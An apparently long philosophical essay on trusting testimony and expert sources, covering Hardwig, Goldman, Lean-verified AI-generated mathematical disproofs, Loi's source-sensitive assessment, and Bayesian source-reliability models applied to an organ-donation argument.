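John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that experts, like lay people, usually have to rely on testimony about evidence they have not seen themselves. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, reporting how long certain short-lived particles last. Building the equipment, collecting the data and analysing millions of photographs had taken many people many years. No single author could have done all of it, partly for lack of time and partly because the work required different specialities, so each had to take some of the others' results on trust.

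Hardwig concluded that people can have good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think someone else does, even if they don't know what that person's reasons are. The alternative is to say that none of the 99 authors had good reason to believe their own result, or that only the group did. Hardwig also thought that people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves will often end up with worse beliefs, because they can rely only on the little evidence they can collect and understand alone. He later concluded in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that scientific knowledge depends partly on scientists' moral character, since a colleague's competence is of little use if the colleague makes up data.

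The bioethicist probably did not conduct every interview. Research assistants may have done some of them, a transcription service typed them up, and a statistician accounted for the families who never replied. So a listener who trusts the bioethicist about Premise 2 is partly trusting the bioethicist's choice of colleagues. A distinguished career in ethics is only weak evidence that the choice was good. Stronger evidence would be that the bioethicist has run interview studies before and that other teams obtained similar results.

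### A novice between two experts

The listener's task gets harder if a second, equally eminent bioethicist says that families' distress is severe and lasts for years. Alvin Goldman discussed this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Goldman's novice either has no opinions about the subject or isn't confident enough in them to use them to choose between the experts. The novice can check some of what experts say, which Goldman calls *exoteric*, but much of it is *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't check it.

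Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a novice in accepting its conclusion. In *direct argumentative justification*, the novice becomes justified in believing the premises and in thinking they support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion for that reason. Anscombe's teachers hope for this kind of justification, but esoteric premises make it difficult. In *indirect argumentative justification*, the novice takes one expert's better performance in the debate as a sign of greater expertise. If one bioethicist answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject, the novice has some reason to favour the first, even without being able to assess the answers. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are poor signs of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

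He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with one side
- what people who are able to judge expertise think of the two experts, including what their credentials show
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Most of this is evidence about the source. Goldman is cautious about counting how many people agree, because agreement adds little when it comes from people who would have agreed anyway. If fifty disciples repeat whatever their guru says, a novice learns little more from them than from the guru alone. Goldman argues that novices can use an expert's track record, even though they presumably could not have judged the past claims any better than the present one. Esoteric claims, which only experts can assess, can become exoteric, meaning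 that anyone can check them. A novice cannot work out whether a solar eclipse will occur on a certain day decades from now, but anyone can look up on that day and see.

The donation experts can't predict anything as easy to check as an eclipse, but they could come close. If one of them had forecast that satisfaction would fall among American families after states gave priority to donors' own authorization, the research that Albertsen cites would count against that expert. Goldman's verdict on the novice's prospects is mixed, which seems right. A listener who finds that both bioethicists have good records and no financial interests may have no basis for choosing between them, and should then stay unsure about Premise 2.

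### Proofs that convince by content alone

A reader can accept a mathematical proof with almost no trust in its author. Kenny Easwaran, in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), calls a proof *transferable* if a competent reader will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. Easwaran introduced the idea to explain why mathematicians do not accept certain very strong evidence as proof. Don Fallis had argued that they have no good reason to refuse it.

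The standard example is a test for prime numbers. If a large odd number is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers will expose this in a quick calculation. Suppose that an author picks ten smaller numbers at random and none of them exposes the number. If the number were not prime, the chance of this happening would be at most

(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million. A long conventional proof may well be more likely than that to contain a mistake. But a reader of the author's paper can confirm only that these ten numbers fail to expose the large one. The reader cannot see that the author chose them at random. For some numbers that are not prime, a dishonest author could hunt for ten that fail and print those. The argument therefore works only for readers who trust the author, and Easwaran thinks that this is why mathematicians refuse to count it as a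 proof. The lobbyist's interviews have the same defect, since ten genuine interviews with contented families are poor evidence if the lobbyist chose which ten to report.

Transferable proofs still require a competent reader with time to check them, but computer checking reduces that requirement. People or AI systems can write a proof in the programming language Lean so that a program checks every step. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges on a shortest route between any two corners. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) explains that the conjecture was that some polynomial in the dimension and the number of facets (the flat sides) always bounds the diameter. Kalai had run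 an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the question.

The optimization researcher Huiberts reasonably accepted the result without having looked at the proof, writing in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI had not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how far its researchers steered the result. Such gaps in what the listener knows about the source would matter a great deal for the donation argument, but they don't affect whether the steps in a Lean file are correct.

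Someone in Huiberts's position still has to trust that Lean works properly and that it accepted this file without extra assumptions. Both are fairly safe to trust, because anyone with a computer can rerun the check and many people use Lean. They also have to trust that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, which Lean cannot check. Hirsch's original question was whether the diameter is ever more than n − d, where n is the number of facets and d is the dimension. Huiberts recounts that Francisco Santos answered it in 2010 with a polyhedron whose diameter was 1.05(n − d). If the formal statement had mistakenly used "n − d" instead of "any polynomial in n and d", Lean could have accepted a correct proof of a result mathematicians had known for sixteen years. Somebody who understands both polytopes and Lean has to read the statement and its definitions. That is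 far less work than reading 57 pages, but everyone else has to trust the people who do it.

What Lean checked can differ from what a paper says in quite ordinary ways. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), an algebra paper, includes a table matching its statements to their Lean versions. The main theorem appears "as stated", but some other results have a different form. One formal definition requires graphs in which every point has at least 7 connections, while the paper requires 5. The paper explains that this is harmless because every random graph it uses has enough connections to meet the stricter requirement. A similar difference arose when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that every space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also the same as the ordinary sphere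 for the purposes of calculus. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The accompanying papers also say that there are infinitely many. A reader who hears that Lean checked a result therefore needs to find out exactly which claim was checked.

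People who can check neither the mathematics nor the formal statement are in the position of Goldman's novice, and can look for independent agreement. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) disproved a conjecture of Alain Connes about when an algebra built from a group determines the group. Zhou had help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, but worked independently of OpenAI, which announced its own disproof at around the same time. Two disproofs are better evidence for a novice than one, though their agreement counts for less because both used OpenAI models, which might make similar mistakes.

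### Dividing an argument into parts

A listener can check some parts of the donation argument but must take others on trust. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) proposes a way to handle such mixtures. Its subject is how AI systems should assess arguments, after Loi found that some chat models rate the same text differently depending on whose name is on it, but his reasoning applies equally to human listeners. In what he calls *verification* contexts, such as mathematical proofs, people can inspect a claim directly and should ignore the source, because it adds nothing that inspection cannot provide. In *testimonial* contexts, they cannot inspect the claim, and the source is evidence. When an argument contains both kinds of claim, Loi recommends that the listener judge its logical structure, internal consistency and mathematics without regard to the source, but consider the source when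 judging empirical premises, claims about institutions, and interpretations that no outsider can check. The listener should also state which parts they judged in each way, so that others can dispute the division.

Loi argues that ignoring the source of an argument is a substantive policy with its own drawbacks, rather than a safe, neutral default, because it discards information about who is speaking, what they would normally say and what they stand to lose by saying something else. When a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, or an environmental group acknowledges the benefits of nuclear power, the logic is the same as if the usual advocates had made the argument, but the fact that this speaker made it is better evidence. He also doubts that anyone could write a complete set of rules in advance for when sources matter, since institutions vary so much in what they lose by departing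 from their usual positions.

Loi adds that the source must really have made the concession, and that it must really work against the source's interests. He mentions that the psychologist Robert Cialdini advises persuaders to acknowledge a weakness before presenting their strengths, because audiences may take the admission as a sign of honesty. If the lobbyist concedes that a few families are upset for a week or two, that may be a tactic. But the listener should take it seriously if the lobbyist concedes that a third of the families are still in serious distress after five years, because that damages Premise 2 and the client's case.

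The table applies Loi's division to the donation argument.

| Part of the argument | What the listener can inspect | What the listener takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The step from premises to conclusion | All of it | Nothing |
| Premise 1 (the wish binds) | The comparison with wills, and Zambrano's objection that consent only permits | Very little, beyond what inheritance law says |
| Premise 2 (distress is mild and brief) | Whether mild, brief distress should give way | The interviews, the handling of missing families, and the judgement that distress was mild |
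| Premise 3 (the register is accurate) | Whether the published figures support it | The people who compiled the figures, and what families told them |
| Premise 4 (nothing else outweighs the wish) | The considerations that the speaker mentions or the listener thinks of | That the speaker looked for others and did not hide any |

The division works well for the step from premises to conclusion, and for Premise 2. A listener who hears the argument from the bioethicist and then from the lobbyist has no reason to reconsider whether it is valid, but if the lobbyist had been the only source, the listener would have had good reason to ask for the transcripts. The listener can also mostly inspect Premise 1, though whether someone who is undecided about it may accept a moral principle on another person's word is a separate question.

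Premise 3 shows that "testimonial" does not always mean "depends on the speaker". A listener who looks up the official figures still relies on testimony, but from the people who run the register. It then hardly matters whether the bioethicist or the lobbyist mentioned the figures, except that the lobbyist may have picked a flattering year.

Loi's distinction also needs to be relative to the listener. He describes verification contexts as ones where claims *can* be assessed by direct inspection, but a proof that a specialist can inspect is testimony for someone who can't follow it or, like Huiberts, hasn't opened it. Similarly, a statistician with the data can move the correction for missing families from the right-hand column of the table to the middle one, but most listeners can't.

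A speaker can move items between those columns. If the bioethicist publishes anonymised transcripts, the list of families who refused and the rules for classifying distress, listeners can check much of Premise 2 themselves, and the files support it equally well when the lobbyist cites them. Premise 4 is harder to make checkable. The bioethicist can describe where they searched for opposing considerations, but a listener would have to repeat the search to find out whether they reported everything they found.

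## How source reliability enters a probability calculation

Until somebody publishes the transcripts, a listener has to decide how much the speaker's word should raise their confidence in Premise 2. It should raise it more if the speaker is the bioethicist than if the speaker is the lobbyist. To calculate how much, the listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing degrees of confidence in response to evidence. This requires estimating how likely the speaker was to make the claim if it is true, and how likely if it is false.

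The rule is easiest to use with odds. A claim that is 80% likely has odds of 4, because 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4. For a claim H and evidence E,

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H).

The last term is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a listener thinks Premise 2 is 50% likely (odds of 1), and the speaker is four times as likely to report mild distress if the distress is mild as if it is severe. The new odds are 1 × 4 = 4, so the listener should be 80% confident in the premise.

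Zenker (2012), in *Bayesian Argumentation*, points out that the theorem is uncontroversial, but that it is difficult to interpret its terms and choose reasonable numbers for them. In this example, the listener needs a reason to think the ratio is 4 rather than 40 or 1.

### A source that may be guessing

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann offered a simple way to calculate the ratio in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a source is either reliable on the matter at issue or not, and the listener gives probability r to its being reliable. A reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one asserts the claim with probability a, whether or not the claim is true. In the basic version a is 0.5, which makes unreliable testimony as good as flipping a coin, as Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch put it in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (2020).

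If the claim is true, the source may assert it because the source is reliable, or because the source is unreliable and happens to assert it anyway. If the claim is false, only the second route is open. So

P(report given H) = r + (1 − r)a

P(report given not-H) = (1 − r)a.

Let h be the listener's confidence in the claim before the report. Putting these values into Bayes' rule gives

P(H given report) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a).

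With h and a both at 0.5, a source with r = 0.2 raises the listener's confidence to 0.60, one with r = 0.6 raises it to 0.80, and one with r = 0.9 raises it to 0.95. The 0.80 follows from counting assertions across 100 claims, half of them true, each with its own source at r = 0.6. Of the 50 true claims, 30 have reliable sources, who all assert them, and 20 have unreliable sources, 10 of whom assert them. Only unreliable sources assert false claims, and 10 of the 20 unreliable sources for the 50 false claims do so. So 40 of the 50 assertions are true.

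The value of a matters as much as r does. The likelihood ratio in this model simplifies to

1 + r / ((1 − r)a),

so with r = 0.6 it is 16 if an unreliable source would assert the claim only one time in ten, but about 2.7 if it would do so nine times in ten. Starting from 50%, the listener ends at 94% in one case and 73% in the other. A debater who argues for whichever side a coin toss assigns has r = 0, which makes the ratio 1, and the listener should not move at all.

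### Strong evidence from a doubtful source

So far the source has only asserted the claim, but a source often also passes on evidence for it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these two roles. An authority's endorsement can itself be the evidence, whereas a laboratory that sends a doctor a test result is passing evidence on. The doctor should be less confident in the diagnosis if the laboratory has been known to mix up samples.

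Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, used a version of the Bovens and Hartmann model to work out what happens when a partly reliable source transmits evidence of varying strength. The table applies the idea to the interviews behind Premise 2, using illustrative numbers throughout. It assumes that the listener starts at 50% and that an unreliable speaker would report favourable interviews half the time, whatever the families said.

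| Likelihood ratio of the interviews themselves | Confidence if r = 0.2 | if r = 0.6 | if r = 0.9 | if r = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (results 80% likely if distress is mild, 20% if not) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 9 (90% and 10%) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 99 (99% and 1%) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Conclusive (100% and 0%) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In this example, the shift produced by the content is multiplied by the source's reliability, r. Interviews with a likelihood ratio of 9 would move a fully trusting listener up by 40 points, from 50% to 90%. A listener who gives the speaker r = 0.6 moves 0.6 times as far, which is 24 points. The shift is exactly proportional to r only because the starting point is even and the numbers are symmetrical, but in general, improving the evidence has a larger effect when the source is more reliable. Improving the interviews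 from the top row to the bottom one moves the listener 18 points further if r = 0.9, and 4 points further if r = 0.2.

The bottom row also shows that confidence has a ceiling. If a speaker has r = 0.6, the listener's confidence should not go above 80%, however impressive the interviews the speaker describes, because an unreliable speaker could have described equally impressive ones. Hahn and colleagues tried a likelihood ratio of almost ten trillion, and confidence still levelled off. A lobbyist who is already near the ceiling therefore gains almost nothing by changing a claim of 40 interviews to 400. Publishing the transcripts would help, and so would a second source. If another speaker with r = 0.6 independently reports the same thing, the odds rise from 4 to 16, and confidence rises to 94%.

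A well-informed source can also lower confidence in a claim by saying something only weakly favourable. Hahn and colleagues describe a reference letter that praises a university applicant, James, for being punctual and polite. If the writer knows James's academic work, the letter should lower the reader's confidence that he is suitable, since such a person would have mentioned his academic ability if it were strong. The same praise from somebody who knows him only socially need not lower it. Similarly, if a bioethicist who has spent years with bereaved families says only that most of them were civil to the nurses, the listener should begin to doubt Premise 2.

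### Experiments on source and content

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people's judgements show this kind of interaction. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues on four topics, such as the safety of a new drug. In the drug dialogue, a character called Dave says the drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. The versions differed in the number of experiments (one or fifty) and in where Dave had read about them (the journal *Science* or a circular email from an address at "wowee.com"). The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the other character should be.

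Both the source and the amount of evidence affected people's ratings. The statistic F compares the differences between conditions with the ordinary scatter in people's answers, and is around 1 when a factor has no effect. It was 247.72 for the source and 101.71 for the amount of evidence. The interaction had a much smaller F, 7.91, but was statistically significant. Fifty experiments reported in *Science* got higher ratings than they would have if the effects of source and evidence simply added together. This counts against an additive rule, though many rules besides Bayes' would also produce an interaction.

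In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink called FIZZ would increase their energy, before and after reading one message about it. The strong message cited tests in which an ingredient improved athletes' speed by 6% and endurance by 7%. The weak message quoted sportspeople who liked the drink, and the very weak message said that the bubbles tingled and that the name sounded energetic. Each message came from either an independent consumer watchdog or a circular email. The source had a modest effect (F = 5.35), the message had a larger one (F = 25.53), and the two interacted substantially (F = 16.16). Only the weak message changed beliefs significantly more when it came from the watchdog; the very weak message offered little support for the claim whichever source it came from.

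The result for the strong message is harder to reconcile with the ceiling. In the table above, the gap between a good source and a bad one widens as the evidence improves, yet people were about as convinced by the test results in the email as in the watchdog's report. Hahn and colleagues consider this pattern compatible with the Bayesian account, because extra evidence moves people less once they are already fairly convinced. They also see the average belief after the watchdog's strong message, only 7.6 out of 10, as a sign of the ceiling, though they acknowledge that people often avoid the ends of a scale. With 20 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The detailed figures may also have made the email itself seem more trustworthy, which the model allows.

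### Attacks on the speaker

If a speaker's reliability, r, limits how convincing their argument can be, the function of an ad hominem attack is to lower r. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, suggest that listeners treat a speaker as almost perfectly reliable until somebody objects. Suppose a woman suggests investing in her own company, and a listener who had no view becomes 99.5% confident that it is a good idea. If a third person then says she is a sociopath, and r drops from 0.99 to 0.5, the listener's confidence drops to 75%.

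The same attack lowers the listener's confidence much less when they have other grounds for the claim. Suppose the listener is already 80% sure that giving up smoking would be good for them, and a doctor advises them to give up. Learning that the doctor smokes may also reduce r from 0.99 to 0.5, but the listener's confidence drops only from 99.9% to 92%. This helps explain why the objection to the doctor seems like a fallacy and the objection to the investor doesn't, although the two have the same form.

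Oaksford and Hahn tested the model on 32 psychology undergraduates, who read 16 dialogues containing personal attacks. In one, somebody dismisses a man's opinion of Ford cars because he "doesn't know the first thing about cars". In another, a woman recommends a contractor, and it turns out that her father-in-law owns the company. Average belief in the speaker's claim was 0.50 before the attack and 0.37 after it. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings, partly because the researchers adjusted four starting beliefs by hand to fit just eight averages. Stronger evidence for the model is that one fixed drop in r, from 0.99 to 0.5, roughly matched all four averages after the attack.

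The experiment also bears on a rival theory, pragma-dialectics, which judges an argument by whether it breaks the rules of a good discussion. One of those rules is that people must not stop each other from putting forward a view, and many personal attacks break it. Students were no less swayed by attacks that broke the rule than by a comparison case that did not. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatai and Oaksford (2015) likewise found that people's beliefs depended on how relevant the attack was to the truth of the claim, and they doubt that jurors could suppress this sensitivity.

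### When the message lowers trust in the messenger

In the model, a report is evidence about the source as well as about the claim. The listener's new confidence that the source is reliable is

P(reliable given report) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a).

This is lower than r whenever h is lower than a, meaning the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source is to assert it. Suppose the bioethicist tells a listener that no overruled family was upset for more than a day. The listener had thought this 10% likely (h = 0.1) and had given the bioethicist a 60% chance of being reliable (r = 0.6). With a = 0.5, the listener's confidence in the claim rises to 31%, while confidence in the bioethicist's reliability drops to 23%.

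A listener can easily count the implausibility twice, first by cutting r to 0.23 because the claim is so unlikely, and then by using the lower figure to work out how much the report should count. That gives 15%, about half the correct answer of 31%, which already allows for the possibility that the bioethicist is unreliable.

If other independent sources then make the same surprising claim, trust in the first source should recover. These illustrative figures use the same starting point, with r = 0.6 for each source.

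| Independent reports so far | Confidence in the claim | Trust in the first source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 88% | 66% |

People do adjust their trust in this way. Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people how likely a UK stock market crash was within six months, and the average answer was 32%. When an economist claimed to be completely certain that a crash was coming, participants thought a crash more likely but trusted the economist less. Their trust in that economist recovered after two more economists agreed, although the first had said nothing further. Participants became less confident that a crash was coming when they learned that all three had studied at the same school and used the same economic theories, and their confidence fell further if the school had a reputation for sloppy teaching. The listener in the donation example should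 likewise be less swayed by three bioethicists who agree if they all come from one department.

Collins and colleagues measured the effects in both directions. In their first pair of experiments, participants read, for example, about Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. He recommended either plenty of drinks or valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the source's reliability rating by about half a point on a 0-to-10 scale, and unexpected claims lowered it by about 1.1 points. When the researchers repeated this with a different group, expected claims raised the rating again, but the result for unexpected claims was inconclusive. In a later experiment, nobody mentioned reliability, but participants still found a second, unrelated claim from the same person about 0.6 points less convincing when the first claim was unexpected than when it was expected.

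This habit can increase disagreement. Suppose two listeners both start with r = 0.6 for a speaker and hear the same report, but one had thought the claim 90% likely and the other 10%. If both calculate correctly, the first now trusts the speaker more (r = 0.73) and the second much less (r = 0.23), so the speaker's next report will move the first listener further than the second. Collins and colleagues note that people can downgrade a source this way without ever learning that the source was wrong, and suggest that this contributes to political polarization.

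### Whether intuitions support the rule

Collins and colleagues found that claims became less convincing when they came from an unreliable source, by about 0.7 points in one group and 1.7 in the other. This does not fit the Bovens and Hartmann model, in which a completely unreliable source is uninformative, so its reports should leave beliefs unchanged. A rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allows for the drop because it includes sources who tend to assert the opposite of the truth.

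The rival model may describe people better, but that does not make the reaction reasonable. Michael's advice would be evidence against his own claim only if drug addicts were anti-reliable about coughs, in Klement's sense, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they are. Participants rated how "convincing" a claim was, and some may have found it less convincing from a disreputable speaker without thinking it less likely to be true.

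People's agreement with Bayes' rule is weak support for the claim that they *ought* to follow it. Zenker warns that what persuades people may not be what should persuade them. A defender of the content-only view could accept every experiment described here and reply that the Cardiff students were committing the genetic fallacy. The experiments are also a lenient test of whether people follow Bayes' rule. Hahn and colleagues mention many studies in which people drew coloured chips from a bag and changed their minds less than the rule requires. They suggest that the participants may have reasonably distrusted the experimenter, who had often arranged the supposedly random draws in advance. That may be right, but if researchers can always add some distrust to the model when people fall short of it, the data will seldom count against the model.

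A better argument for using the source is that it makes listeners more accurate. Suppose a listener hears 100 reports from sources with r = 0.9 and 100 from sources with r = 0.2, all on claims with a prior probability of 50%. On average, 95 of the first hundred and 60 of the second will be true. A listener who ignores the source can do no better than to be 77.5% confident in every report. Each listener's score is the average squared gap between their confidence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The listener who ignores the source scores 0.174, and the one who uses it scores 0.144. The argument does not depend on anyone's intuitions, but it requires the listener to have roughly the right values of r.

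### Where the figures come from

Bayes' rule does not supply those values, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian approach does not say how to judge a source's initial reliability. A source's track record can help estimate r, but r is not the proportion of its claims that turn out true, because some guesses are right by luck. For example, when claims start with a 50% probability of being true and a = 0.5, a source whose assertions are true 80% of the time has r = 0.6.

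A source can have a good record even if its claims are nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that the facts favour a lobbyist's client in 90 out of 100 disputes, and that the lobbyist always claims they do when this is true and 80% of the time when it is false. The lobbyist will then make 98 favourable claims, of which 90, or 92%, are true. But the likelihood ratio is only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so a listener who starts at 50% on Premise 2 should go up to 56%, not 92%. To judge the lobbyist, the listener needs to know what the lobbyist claimed in the ten disputes where the facts did not favour the client.

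Most speakers have no record a listener can look up, so the listener has to judge their reliability by a group they belong to. Participants in Madsen and colleagues' study did this, on average rating economists' reliability at 0.60 and biologists' at 0.73 before any economist or biologist had spoken. But every speaker belongs to many groups. The bioethicist is an academic, a person who has run interview studies, a campaigner against the veto and perhaps the author of a forthcoming book about it. These groups may have very different records, and probability theory has no rule for choosing among them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

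The narrowest group that fits a speaker resembles the speaker most closely, but it contains only the speaker, who may have made just four checkable claims. It makes sense to start from a broader group and give the speaker's own record more weight as it grows. Suppose that bioethicists' checkable claims are true 60% of the time, and that the listener treats this as equivalent to 20 earlier claims by this speaker, 12 of them true. If the speaker's own four claims were all true, the estimate becomes 16 out of 24, or 67%. If the speaker had made 40 claims, all true, it would be 52 out of 60, or 87%. The more a group's members differ in reliability, the fewer claims the group should count for, and bioethicists probably differ a great deal.

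Group membership can be evidence even when using it is uncomfortable. Cao et al. (2018) consider a man and a woman who have each performed surgery. Not everyone who performs surgery is a doctor. If the man is initially more likely than the woman to be a doctor, and performing surgery is equally strong evidence for both, then by Bayes' rule he is still more likely to be one after the surgery is taken into account. But the hospital's staff list would show whether each of them is a doctor, and when individual information is that easy to get, a listener has little excuse for relying on the group.

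Even after a group is chosen, the calculation depends on an assumption that Hahn and colleagues state openly, that the source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true. This is doubtful for Premise 2. If the premise is false, some families may be too upset to be interviewed, and their absence could mislead even an honest bioethicist. Suppose that r is 0.9 if distress is mild but only 0.3 if it is severe. A listener who uses the average of 0.6 will end up 80% confident in the premise. The right calculation uses 0.95 for the probability of the report if the premise is true and 0.35 if it is false, which gives 73%. The remedy is to estimate those two probabilities directly instead of using a single reliability figure.

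### Arguments against the speaker's interest

The father-in-law in Oaksford and Hahn's dialogue matters because the woman might have recommended his company even if it were no good. Her interest raises *a* in the formula. When a claim goes against the speaker's interest, *a* should be low, so under the same formula the speaker's assertion is stronger evidence for the claim.

Suppose the lobbyist has r = 0.2. If an unreliable lobbyist would say nine times in ten that distress is mild, hearing it raises a listener's confidence only from 50% to 56%. Now suppose the lobbyist instead says that a third of the families were still in serious distress after five years, which an unreliable lobbyist would say only one time in twenty. The likelihood ratio is 1 + 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.05) = 6, so hearing this should raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 86%. A bioethicist with r = 0.6 and no stake in the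 matter could raise it only to 80%.

The concession is strong evidence only because a is low, so anything that raises a weakens it. This is why Loi requires the concession to be genuine and against the speaker's interests. Opponents like to circulate damaging quotations, some of which are invented or cut short. If there is a 5% chance, whether or not the claim is true, that such a quotation would reach the listener even though the lobbyist had not made the concession, confidence in the claim drops from 86% to about 76%. Searching through many speakers for a helpful remark also weakens the evidence. If 200 lobbyists work on transplantation, at least one of them will probably say almost any given thing, so an opponent who searched through all of them has found much weaker evidence than a listener who asked one.

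A concession that does the speaker no harm is no stronger as evidence than the same statement from an equally reliable, disinterested speaker. If an unreliable lobbyist would admit half the time that a few families are upset for a week, hearing the admission raises confidence in it only from 50% to 60%, just as it would from a disinterested speaker with r = 0.2. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a concession harms or benefits the speaker. A think tank that breaks with its usual allies may lose donors, or it may gain a lot of attention and some new donors.

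The claim at issue must itself go against the speaker's interest. If the lobbyist admits that the client once paid a fine for late accounts, that admission is very weak evidence about bereaved families. It might raise r a little by suggesting that the lobbyist is generally honest, but it does not lower a for Premise 2, which the client still wants people to believe.

Finally, the speaker has to know something about the subject, because when r is 0, the likelihood ratio is 1 however low a is. If an association of bereaved families argued for abolishing the veto, it would deserve extra credit on Premise 2, because its members have a reason to want the opposite conclusion and some experience of the distress in question. It would deserve no extra credit for a claim about how abolition affects the supply of organs, unless it had studied the matter.

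### From one premise to the whole argument

A listener who has found the donation argument valid still needs the probability that all four premises are true together to judge whether it is sound. Eva and Hartmann conclude that the Bayesian theory of argumentation need not conflict with classical logic, and can justify and enrich its norms. One link between the two is that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as probable as all its premises taken together.

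When several premises depend on the same speaker, it is a mistake to calculate their probabilities separately and multiply them. Suppose Premises 2 and 4 each start at 50%, neither makes the other more or less likely, and the same bioethicist, with r = 0.6, vouches for both. An unreliable bioethicist tosses a separate coin for each. Each premise is now 80% likely. Multiplying gives 64% for the pair, but the correct figure is 70%, because both premises are true if the bioethicist is reliable. If the listener is also 70% confident in Premise 1 and 90% confident in Premise 3, on grounds unrelated to the bioethicist, the argument has about a 44% chance of being sound.

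The same connection can also lower confidence in the speaker's other claims. If the listener discovers a weighty objection that the bioethicist left out, Premise 4 is false, and confidence in Premise 2 should drop from 80% back to 50%. That drop is too large, because the model assumes that reliable sources never make mistakes, so one false report shows that the source is unreliable. If a reliable bioethicist would still get one claim in twenty wrong, confidence should drop only to 56%. The argument is unsound either way, but anyone who hopes to repair it should now ask someone else about the families.

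## Whether checking the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

A listener can rely less on the bioethicist by asking someone else about the families or by checking the argument. In principle, a listener who has read every transcript, followed every step and found no mistake no longer needs to know who the speaker is, but most listeners can't do that much checking.

### A geologist and a delinquent

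Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines two people who make equally surprising claims about rocks. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Neither gives any reasons, and a listener, Arthur, thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely and Charles's 10%. Two other people, David and Ernie, make surprising claims about physics. David explains his in detail, with references. Ernie's explanation depends on several leaps of faith, though he says it is the best he can give. Arthur again thinks the first claim, David's, is 90% likely and Ernie's 10%.

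Arthur now learns that Barry and Charles have written out full technical cases, which are equally good and have references that check out. He also learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials. Yudkowsky argues that Barry now has at best a minor advantage over Charles, while David keeps a large one over Ernie. Credentials add little for people who fully know the argument, though people who know the credentials still want to hear the argument.

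Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. It runs for ten minutes at a time, and the sidewalk is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it stops. So when the sprinkler is running, the sidewalk is slippery with probability 90%. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should think a slippery sidewalk 9% likely. Someone who knows both facts should say 90%, exactly as if they knew only about the sprinkler. Night makes the sidewalk slippery only by way of the sprinkler:

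night → sprinkler → slippery sidewalk

The sprinkler therefore *screens off* the night. Once someone knows the sprinkler is running, learning that it is night no longer changes the probability that the sidewalk is slippery. This would not hold if dew also made the sidewalk slippery at night, because night would then affect the sidewalk in a way that doesn't depend on the sprinkler.

Yudkowsky draws a similar chain for experts:

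truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments, and experts who see those arguments come to believe the claims. A listener who knows only what the expert believes can reason backwards along the chain to the truth. A listener who already knows how good the argument is gains nothing from the last link, so

P(truth given argument and expert) = P(truth given argument).

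Knowing an expert's opinion does not, in turn, make the argument irrelevant, because the argument is the expert's evidence about the truth. If a doctor says that a bone is broken, a radiologist can still learn something from the X-ray, since the doctor may have misread it.

The equation follows from the diagram, so the question is whether the diagram is right. Yudkowsky explicitly assumes that Arthur knows enough to understand the technical arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises". He also says that before ignoring Ernie's credentials, Arthur has to believe that Ernie has stated every step he took and all the support he relied on.

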